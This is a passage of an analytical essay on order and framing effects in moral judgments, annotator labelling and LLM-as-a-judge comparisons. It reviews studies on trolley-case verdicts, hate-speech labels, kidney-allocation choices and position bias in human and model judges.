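Demaree-Cotton's criticism centres on this point. She argues that a verdict is unreliable only if the person would have been likely enough to reach a different one in the other order. She estimates that chance from the difference between the percentages in the two orders. In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people read about a man called Nick who lies about a defect to sell his car. Among those who first read about a stranger as the buyer, 88% thought it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read about a friend. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22% chance that order determined a given person's judgment.

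She made the same calculation for the other studies she could find on wording and order. Where either had a significant effect, on average about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same if the wording or order had been different. In the 2012 study, for example, order changed the share of people who thought lucky and unlucky wrongdoers equally bad by only 8 points for one set of questions and 4 for another. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%, and most of these shifts are far below that. The same method gives shifts of 21 points for Push and Switch and 24 for Drop and Switch in the 2015 results, close to her average of about 20.

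But the difference between two groups shows only the net shift, as it did in the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore. Suppose 24% of people would equate Push and Switch in one order and 45% in the other. Then at least 21% would answer differently in the two orders, and as many as 69% would if nobody equated the cases in both. The published percentages are compatible with any figure in that range, so the 80% is only an upper limit on the share of stable judgments.

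In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) object that every previous study of moral framing effects had compared different groups of people. They tested the same people under different framings, for four types of effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of moral judgments.

A verdict that would have changed in the other order is not necessarily wrong. If one of the two answers is right, a person whose answer flips with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other. When the two orders are equally common, a flip rate of 20% therefore implies an error rate of at least 10%. The error rate could be higher, because people who give the same answer in both orders may be wrong both times.

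A shift in an average rating is even harder to translate into mistakes. The one-point rise for Switch could mean that everyone moved by one point, from "slightly good" to "neutral", or that a quarter of people moved by four. It might also reflect how people use the scale, since someone who has just given Push a 5 may rate Switch relative to that number without having changed their mind about Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman preferred the measure of equal ratings partly because this problem affects it less, although a one-point difference is enough to turn "the same" into "different".

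The philosopher Joshua May is more optimistic. He thinks moral beliefs can survive framing effects because most judgments don't change and the rest shift only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues dispute his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) and argue that framing effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were right.

One reason to agree with them is that moral theories rest on many verdicts. Suppose a theory depends on five cases, and for each of them a person has an 80% chance of giving the same verdict in either order. If the chances are independent, only about a third of people would have five stable verdicts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they may not be independent. As Demaree-Cotton points out, an average instability of 20% could mean that everyone is unstable a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are unstable all the time. In the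 second situation, most people could safely build theories on their verdicts if they could tell which group they belonged to. The experiments she reviewed do not show which situation is the real one.

She also doubts that results from trolley cases apply to moral judgment in general, because the cases are strange and most people have no strong stake in them. In research on framing outside ethics, effects shrink or vanish when people hold firm attitudes or feel personally involved. Someone who thinks torturing a child is wrong will presumably think so whatever they have just read. This is a good reason not to extend the argument to every moral belief. It is a weaker defense of philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less affected by order.

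### Whether experts are different

The expertise defence, the reply that philosophers are experts, initially rested on an analogy with mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts just because untrained people have poor intuitions about infinity. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) note in *Moral intuitions* that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors.

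Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments. These skills evidently do not lead philosophers to give the same verdict on Switch in both orders. In one study of experts in another field, intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to the "saved" and "die" wording.

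In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether moral philosophers are less susceptible than laypeople to five other biases. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. Philosophers showed no significant effect here, but they did in a version of the disaster scenarios. Over all five biases, the difference between the groups was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage for particular biases, but that nobody can predict which ones without experiments. The study does not alter the earlier findings on order, because case order was not among the five biases and every participant saw the scenarios in the same sequence.

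Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, raises a different problem, which concerns what philosophers are doing when they answer. They have met these cases before, have probably taught them, and may have published on them. The obvious thing for them to do is to repeat the opinion they already hold, and order should not affect that, even if their opinion was badly formed to begin with. Rini therefore finds the 2012 result puzzling whether or not philosophers are experts, and she considers four explanations:

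- Some respondents were not really trained in moral philosophy.
- Some answered too carelessly to recognize the cases.
- Some had never formed a view. In a large survey of philosophers, only 47.9% simply accepted switching or not switching in the trolley case. The rest chose answers such as leaning one way or saying that there was no fact of the matter.
- Some had formed views that changed from one occasion to another.

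Rini argues that philosophers' views threaten the expertise defence only if the views are unstable and the philosophers who hold them believe they are stable. A philosopher who knows that her opinion on Switch wavers will not base a theory on it. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order affected non-philosophers' judgments less when they felt confident about them, which suggests that people can tell when their judgments are unstable.

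The 2015 study addressed most of this. The waiting time and the instructions to reflect made careless answers less likely, and the questions about familiarity and stability identified the philosophers who should have had an answer ready. The order effect was as large among those who reported a stable opinion as among the rest. Either their opinions were less stable than they believed, or they did not rely on those opinions when judging the cases.

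It is not entirely clear what those answers meant, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked near the end of the questionnaire whether respondents had held a stable opinion on the whole topic, whereas Wright measured confidence in particular judgments. A philosopher might say yes to the general question and still be unsure about Switch. Rini recommends asking the same philosophers about the same cases at two different times, recording their confidence, and allowing them to answer that they have no settled view. This would measure instability directly, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman inferred it from differences between groups in both of their studies. It would also show whether the philosophers whose verdicts change are the ones who build theories on those verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson would equate Push and Switch in one order and distinguish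 them in the other.

### Where independent support might come from

If verdicts on cases like Switch do need support, it might come from simpler judgments. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people can know without argument which facts count for or against an act, but not which act is right. Someone might be unsure whether to divert the trolley but have no doubt that the one person's death counts against diverting it and the five people's survival counts in favour.

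In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) tested whether judgments of moral relevance resist four framing effects, two of which are effects of case order. He concluded that the results are not a strong defence of intuitionism, but that they shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that framing effects make these judgments unreliable.

Even these judgments were less secure than Ross might have expected. In Andow's first experiment, with 199 people, about a quarter did not agree that causing an innocent bystander's death counts against an act. In the second, which asked each person about both Switch and a version of Push, 17% were inconsistent about whether the death counted against acting, and 20% about whether saving five people counted in favour. Someone who accepts both considerations still has to decide how much weight each deserves,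 and the verdict on Switch was supposed to help with that decision.

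## Annotators labelling items one after another

In the trolley experiments, researchers arranged a few cases so that an order effect would show. Annotators who label data for AI systems judge dozens or hundreds of items in a sitting, usually in random order. Order effects in their labels are harder to spot because a second group rarely judges the same items in a different order.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn got around this in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017) by checking whether each label helps to predict the next one from the same annotator, a relationship that statisticians call autocorrelation. In a short made-up example, an annotator marks comments as hateful (H) or not hateful (N), and an expert has marked the same comments.

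| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | H | H | H | N | H | H | H | N |
| Annotator | H | H | N | N | H | H | N | N |

Two mistakes in eight is unremarkable, but both came right after the annotator had labelled two comments in a row "hateful", and both times she switched to "not hateful". Of the comments that the expert called hateful, the annotator agreed on two of the four that followed her own label of "hateful", and on the only one that followed her label of "not hateful". If thousands of labels showed the same pattern, the autocorrelation would be negative, meaning that giving a label makes her less likely to give it again.

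One possible cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next. If the annotator expects about half the comments to be hateful, a third H in a row seems unlikely to her, so she leans towards N. Another possible cause is contrast, as comments 2 and 6 may have been so vile that comments 3 and 7 seemed mild beside them. The labels fit both explanations, so a researcher would have to vary the comments to tell them apart. A long run of mildly hateful comments should strengthen the gambler's fallacy, while a single vicious one should be enough for contrast. Positive autocorrelation would suggest assimilation, which could happen if the annotator starts from her last score and adjusts it too little.

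### Four tasks and their autocorrelation

Mathur and colleagues fitted a regression to each dataset:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $Y_t$ is a worker's label for the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is that worker's label for the previous item, and $G_t$ is the expert's label for the current item (for translations, the average score from at least 15 workers). If workers respond only to the current item, $\beta_1$ is zero. For yes-or-no labels, they used the logistic version of this formula.

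| Task | $\beta_1$ for the better workers |
|---|---|
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | −0.169 |
| Which of two events happened first? | −0.567 |
| How strongly does a headline express each emotion? | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | +0.030 |

The first two coefficients are on a different scale from the last two. In the event task, −0.567 means that a worker with a 50% chance of choosing an answer after choosing the other one would have only a 36% chance of choosing it after just having chosen it. In the sentence task, the chance of repeating the answer would be 46%. Mathur and colleagues say that either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain these results. The gambler's fallacy seems more likely for the event task, since it is hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair look more or less "first".

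Neither effect was significant when the analysis included every worker. Some workers had given all their items the same label, which would hide any tendency to alternate. Excluding them is enough to make the remaining labels alternate slightly more, but this effect is too small to fully explain the coefficients for the event task.

In the translation task, scores moved slightly towards the previous score. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. The coefficient was 0.192 among workers who had failed the quality checks. Among good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they needed time to settle on how to use the scale.

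### When every annotator sees the same order

In all four datasets, the researchers who collected the labels shuffled the items once and gave the same order to every worker assigned to a set. This is convenient, but it turns a bias in individual workers into a bias in the dataset. Suppose that seeing a bad translation lowers a worker's score for the next one by 0.1. If all 15 workers see the bad translation first, their average score for the next one is also 0.1 too low. If each worker has a separate random order, some see the second translation after a bad one and others after a good one, so the errors largely cancel.

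Averaging workers' translation scores helps little when the workers share the same order. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Part of this gap may not be an order effect, since the comparison does not control for translation quality, and the coefficient for good workers implies a gap of only about 0.07. Good translations may have been next to each other by chance in the few orders used, and adding workers would not correct that either.

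Mathur and colleagues did not expect the bias to change the ranking of whole translation systems, because each system's output appeared at random points in the sequence. But the scores of individual translations are still biased, and developers use such scores to train automatic measures of quality. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order.

This remedy deals with the influence of neighbouring items, but it cannot stop an annotator's standards from drifting over a session. For example, in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, one of the two annotators called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, such drift changes the overall rate more than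 it changes comparisons between groups of items.

Random order also rules out active learning, which selects the items whose labels would improve the model most. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, advises weighing the savings from active learning against the bias it may introduce.

### Hate speech labels

Labelling a tweet as hateful is closer to a moral judgment than deciding which event happened first. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested how the layout of this kind of task affects the labels, using 20 tweets and 1,007 annotators. Annotators coded 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the question about hate speech came before the one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came second.

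The team's conference slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), show that the two versions differed in more than question order. Annotators who started with offensive language saw the hate speech question only if they had answered "yes" to the first one. A tweet that an annotator considered hateful but not offensive therefore could not count as hate speech in that version. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had annotators answer both questions about every tweet. The rates were then 29.6% with hate speech first and 28.2% with it second, a gap of 1.4 points instead of 7.3. The tweets were different too, so the conditional question may not account for the whole change, but 7.3 points probably overestimates the effect of order.

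The 2022 experiment also showed a contrast effect between tweets. Annotators labelled a middling group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet and 33% of the time after a more hateful one. This 18-point difference is much larger than anything in the translation data, though it appears in the slides only as "some evidence".

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked instead for gradual change in labels over a batch. They reanalysed the 2023 experiment, in which 908 Americans labelled 3,000 tweets in batches of 50, with 15 annotators for each batch. Tweets were assigned to batches and ordered at random, so without an order effect the share of "yes" labels should have stayed level from the first position to the last. The share fell, and the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled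 hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

They considered several causes:

- **Fatigue or boredom.** Tired annotators take less care. They cannot simply have been clicking at random, since that would have moved both rates towards 50%. The rate for offensive language started above 50% and fell, but the rate for hate speech started well below 50% and fell further. Fatigue would have to make people favour "no".
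- **Learning.** Annotators may become more accurate with practice. Fewer "yes" labels would then mean fewer false alarms.
- **Shifting standards.** Earlier tweets change how later ones look. After dozens of insults, another may no longer seem worth marking.

Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue, partly because the decline showed no clear pattern across the five screen layouts they compared. But they acknowledge that the data cannot separate these causes, because all 15 annotators of a batch saw the tweets in the same order. A break halfway through would help distinguish fatigue from learning, because rest should reverse only fatigue.

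The shared order also makes the decline less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The standard errors are the size expected if all 44,550 labels were independent. But each tweet appeared at only one position, so if the late positions happened to contain milder tweets, that would show up in all 15 annotators' labels. If two annotators' labels for the same tweet correlate at about 0.3, the correct standard errors are more than twice as large. The decline for offensive language would then still be about two and a half standard errors from zero, but the decline for hate speech would be less than two.

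### From single items to preference labels

Hate speech labels closely resemble moral labels because in both, a person judges one case at a time against a loosely defined standard that can shift. Preference labels differ because the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. If the previous item has made her harsher, she should rate both responses lower by about the same amount, and her choice should often stay the same. Contrast effects measured on single items may therefore overstate the effect on comparisons.

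Of the tasks Mathur and colleagues studied, choosing which of two events came first was the most like a preference comparison, and it showed the strongest tendency to alternate. An annotator who has picked the left-hand response three times in a row might feel that the right-hand one is due. If responses are assigned to sides at random, this would mostly add noise. An earlier pair could also change what the annotator looks for. After rejecting a response with dangerous medical advice, she may give more weight to safety in the next pair, even if the two responses differ only slightly in safety. This is a conjecture, but such an effect would be harder to dismiss as noise.

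There is little direct evidence on sequence effects in preference labels. One reason, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, is that public preference datasets rarely record what annotators had already seen or how long they had been working. They also hypothesize that prolonged exposure to distressing material shifts annotators' preferences, and they describe a plan to test this but have no data yet.

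Other recent studies measure something nearby:

- **Drift in accuracy.** *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses image labels that crowd workers gave in a recorded order, 200 images each. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The study picked that person as an extreme case.
- **Repeated labels.** In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical sentiment labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over seven batches. The study reads this as a sign of fatigue, but there were only three annotators, and runs also lengthen when one label becomes more common.
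- **Repeated preferences.** For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight.

The last result concerns preference labels directly. It shows that many of them are fragile, but not that order is the cause, since the participants may have forgotten their reasons or changed their minds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value, and that whatever is salient at that moment influences that preference. They recommend repeating items and randomizing their order as routine checks. Removing the least consistent annotators from two human feedback datasets reversed the majority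 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Choosing the same kidney patient twice

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a more thorough test of stability, in which people chose who should receive a donated kidney. They saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

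In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, so two answers from the same person to the same pair would differ about a fifth of the time. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the reason. These reversals were most common when the person's other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims.

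Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict each person's choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable because no model can always match a person who answers the same question in two ways.

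Some participants relied on fewer features over time. They might have been tired or working out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues note that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue but learn from those that reflect what people care about.

Neither study isolates a sequence effect. Because the order of the pairs, the sides and the features was random, a reversal could come from any of these, or from mood, inattention or a real change of mind. If the records show the order in which each person saw the pairs, researchers could add the preceding choice to the analysis, as Mathur and colleagues did.

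The kidney results also matter for measuring flip rates in trolley cases. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdict on a sacrificial dilemma when they judged it again later. An experiment that tests the same people in two orders therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same order twice. If 20% of verdicts reverse when the order changes and 15% reverse when it does not, the change of order accounts for only 5 percentage points.

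## People and models choosing between two responses side by side

Position bias can affect even the first pair of a session, when no earlier item can influence the annotator. Researchers measure it in two ways.

One way to measure position bias is to assign responses to slots at random and count how often judges choose each slot. Random assignment makes the responses in both slots equally good on average, so a judge without position bias should choose each slot about half the time. The other way is to show the same pair in both orders and measure the flip rate, which is how often the judge's choice of response changes. The flip rate requires two judgments per pair, but the first method requires only one, so researchers can often count slot choices from existing data.

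The two measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. In this made-up example, three judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders and must pick one of the two responses each time.

| | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Same response both times | Choices going to first slot | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Judge B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 40% |
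| Judge C | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70% | 40% |

Judge B picks each position equally often, but 40 of her 100 verdicts reverse when the two responses are swapped. The share of verdicts she gives to each position doesn't reveal these reversals. Judge C reverses just as often, but in those cases always picks whichever response is shown first.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A judge who prefers the same response in both orders picks each slot once, so only the flips can tilt the slot share. If F is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and S the share on which she picks the second slot both times, then

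$$\text{first-slot share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - S}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = F + S$$

A judge who picks each slot half the time can therefore have any flip rate. Otherwise, the flip rate must be at least twice the distance between the first slot's share of picks and 50%. For example, a judge who picks the first slot 70% of the time must flip on at least 40% of pairs.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a real counterpart to Judge B. They had GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, compare 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders. When the prompt put the summaries before the article, the model chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second for 12.3%. Its choices split almost evenly between first and second position (49.5%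 to 50.5%), but its verdict changed with the order in nearly a quarter of pairs.

Some flips come from ordinary wavering, as in the kidney experiments, rather than from order. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two extreme cases. In the first, the judge has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p, whatever the order. This judge flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% if p is 0.8 and never more than 50%. In the second, the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q. This judge flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 50%. Wavering alone therefore can't explain a flip rate well above 50%, but a lower rate could come from wavering, mild position bias, or both. The study's Gemma judge followed the first slot in an estimated 88% of its choices, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 79%. The Llama and Qwen judges flipped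 less than 50% of the time, so the cause can't be determined from their flip rates.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model judged pairs of statements for political science studies. When 493 requests were repeated in the same order, the model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so order probably caused most of these flips. Despite the similar flip rates, the model leaned towards the second statement in the first study and had almost no lean in the second.

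### Human annotators

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia released for training reward models. Three to five annotators usually compared each pair of responses, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators disagreed so much that the average rounded to zero. With about 9,000 tasks, chance would almost never produce a gap of 5.1 percentage points. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 of those points.

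Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Annotators may have been more impressed by the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the responses in the second slot. If the second explanation is right, the gap reflects a real difference in quality and the annotators may have had no position bias.

Before choosing, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately, and Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. This doesn't establish that Response 2 was more helpful, because annotators could see both responses while rating them, and a bias towards the later response could have raised its rating too. Presenting some of the pairs in reverse order would have shown whether the difference came from quality or position.

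Wang and colleagues consider the gap small compared with the position bias of 25% to 75% that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 for GPT-4 and Claude. However, the gap is the difference in how often annotators chose each position, while Zheng's figures are closer to how often a model's choice changed when the responses were swapped. Swapping the responses could have changed the annotators' choices on far more than 5% of pairs without widening the gap.

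*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in the opposite direction across its 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. When annotators did not declare a tie, they preferred the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Each pair came from two of five models, though, so these figures measure annotator bias only if the responses were labelled at random.

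An even split can be just as uninformative about position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 comparisons from three datasets of human preferences. The preferred response came second almost exactly half the time. The researchers had randomly assigned responses to the slots after people made their choices, so the split would have been about equal even if every annotator had picked the response on the left.

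Two studies avoided these problems by showing people the same pairs in both orders. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare responses on a smartphone, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the options swapped. On average, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same, and the annotators showed no particular preference for either position.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a much less reassuring result from 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw 15 pairs of answers in both orders and chose the more coherent answer each time. On average, workers chose the same slot both times in 20% of pairs. That figure covers only the slot, first or second, where this happened more often, so workers switched answers when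 the order changed in between 20% and 40% of pairs. Random choices would give 25% for each slot, or 50% in total.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- **Ties.** The annotators in *PARIKSHA* could declare a tie. Someone who finds two responses equally good can say so in both orders, whereas Koo's workers had to choose, and a person with no real preference may just pick the same side again.
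- **Majority votes.** In *PARIKSHA*, the verdict on each pair was the majority vote of three annotators, which smooths out individual wavering. Suppose all three prefer the same response and each has a 90% chance of voting for it. One annotator would give the same verdict twice 82% of the time, but the majority would do so about 95% of the time. A lean that all three shared would not cancel in this way.
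- **Care.** Annotators in *PARIKSHA* had to record a spoken reason for every choice and took about five minutes over each judgment. This may have made careless answers rarer.

Pairs that were easy to judge are a less convincing explanation. Many comparisons in *PARIKSHA* paired a strong model with one that was poor at Indian languages, but Koo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models.

Neither study repeated pairs in their original order, so it is unclear how many of the flips would have happened anyway. The 68% agreement on repeated pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that ordinary inconsistency could account for all the flips among Koo's workers, although participants in that study had a longer gap between judgments and could rate the responses as about the same. The best human evidence is therefore compatible with anything from a negligible to a substantial position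 bias.

### Language models as labellers

People and models took the same swap test in both studies, and the best models did about as well as the people. GPT-4 was also more than 90% consistent in *PARIKSHA*. In the tests by Koo and colleagues, GPT-4 chose whichever response came first, in both orders, in 17% of pairs, and whichever came second in 6%. The rate for its favoured slot was therefore slightly lower than the workers' 20%. Other models did much worse. Vicuna, a small open model, chose the first response in both orders in 32% of pairs, and Falcon, a larger one, did so in 74%.

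Developers were already considering such models as a replacement for human annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early study of AI feedback first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries. When the order was swapped, the large model chose the same position in 18% of pairs, the small model in 21% and the extra-small model in 56%. Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human annotators were highly confident, so these were not close calls.

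Lee and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, perhaps because they judge content more reliably. Size did not determine the direction of the bias. When the large model chose the same slot in both orders, it chose the first slot 94% of the time, while the small model chose the second slot 91% of the time. A developer who pooled labels from these two models would see a fairly even split between slots, even though each model clearly favored one.

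Flip rates varied even more across a wider range of older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 test runs and found that position decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 picked the first text only 11% of the time when judging film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time when judging product descriptions.

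The analysis by Wedgwood and colleagues gives more recent figures. Its random slots reveal nothing about people, but they do provide a fair test of the models, which saw the responses in those slots. All three models chose the second response more than half the time:

| Model | Chose second response | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 6% |
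| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 22% |

With so many pairs, even the smallest of these leans is too large to be due to chance. The last column gives the minimum flip rate, which is twice the distance from 50%. Each model saw each pair in only one order, so the true flip rates are unknown and could be far higher.

Mikhailov and colleagues did show their pairs in both orders, to twelve models, and allowed ties. Some of their results:

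| Model | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 kept about the same share of their verdicts, but only Llama clearly favoured one slot. The three columns do not add up to 100% because a verdict can also change from a tie to a preference, or from a preference to a tie. For Qwen3-32B, such changes were about twice as common as full reversals.

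Ties also complicate comparisons between studies. Zarei and colleagues ran their test with and without an option to call the summaries equal. With the article placed before the summaries, GPT-5-mini flipped on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose one. When it could also declare a tie, full reversals fell to 12.8%, but in another 26.4% of pairs it called the summaries equal in one order and preferred one of them in the other. The option therefore cut inconsistency by about half if only full reversals count, but raised it to 39.2% if every change counts. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the option, yet its flip rate in the same layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the prompt offered it.

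### The same model on different tasks

A model's lean can even reverse when the layout of the prompt changes. Zarei and colleagues put the news article either before or after the two summaries. These are the shares of pairs on which each model chose the same slot in both orders, with no option for a tie:

| Model | Article before summaries: first slot / second slot | Article after summaries: first slot / second slot |
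|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the models favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 overwhelmingly preferred the first summary when the article came before the summaries, but preferred the second when the article came after them. Describing these preferences as primacy or recency effects would therefore reflect the layout as much as the model.

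These flip rates may be higher than usual because the summaries were so alike. Zarei and colleagues had made each one about a tenth as long as its article, since judges otherwise tended to favour the longer summary. They suggest that models choose by position when they can't detect a difference in quality. If so, the most similar pairs should flip most often, but the flipped pairs were barely more alike than the others on a standard measure of similarity in meaning (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical). Zarei and colleagues reply that nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart. That would explain why similarity did not predict the flips, but it also means that their experiment could not really test their explanation.

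Differences between tasks are just as large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with human verdicts. They measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%, without giving the direction. Among the models they tested were:

| Model | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
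| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

On average, the order of the responses affected large, recent models less, but there were exceptions. It affected GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, more than GPT-4o, which was almost two years older, and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

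The two models at the bottom of the table also gave some of the most repeatable answers. When Norman and colleagues asked them the same questions again, both scored at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with their earlier answers. A judge that always picked the response shown first would score 1. Repeating questions in the same order therefore cannot detect position bias, although it can measure how much a judge's answers vary.

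A model that shows little position bias on MT-Bench may show much more on other material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a modest lean on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a standard collection of news summaries, it chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced on the same summaries, with 68 pairs for the second slot and 38 for the first.

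Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first and second responses almost equally often on MT-Bench, but it had one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models compared a sound design for a machine learning study with a copy containing a planted flaw. These results need not conflict, because order could have swayed some of its MT-Bench choices toward the first response and others toward the second, leaving the totals even.

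On some items in *Tampered ML*, a model picked the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. Another model then read the first model's explanation for its correct answer. These explanations identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of cases for Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for Haiku 4.5, so most of the correct answers were not lucky guesses. The models could find the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed design in the other, which suggests that order affects how they examine the material as well as which slot they choose when in doubt.

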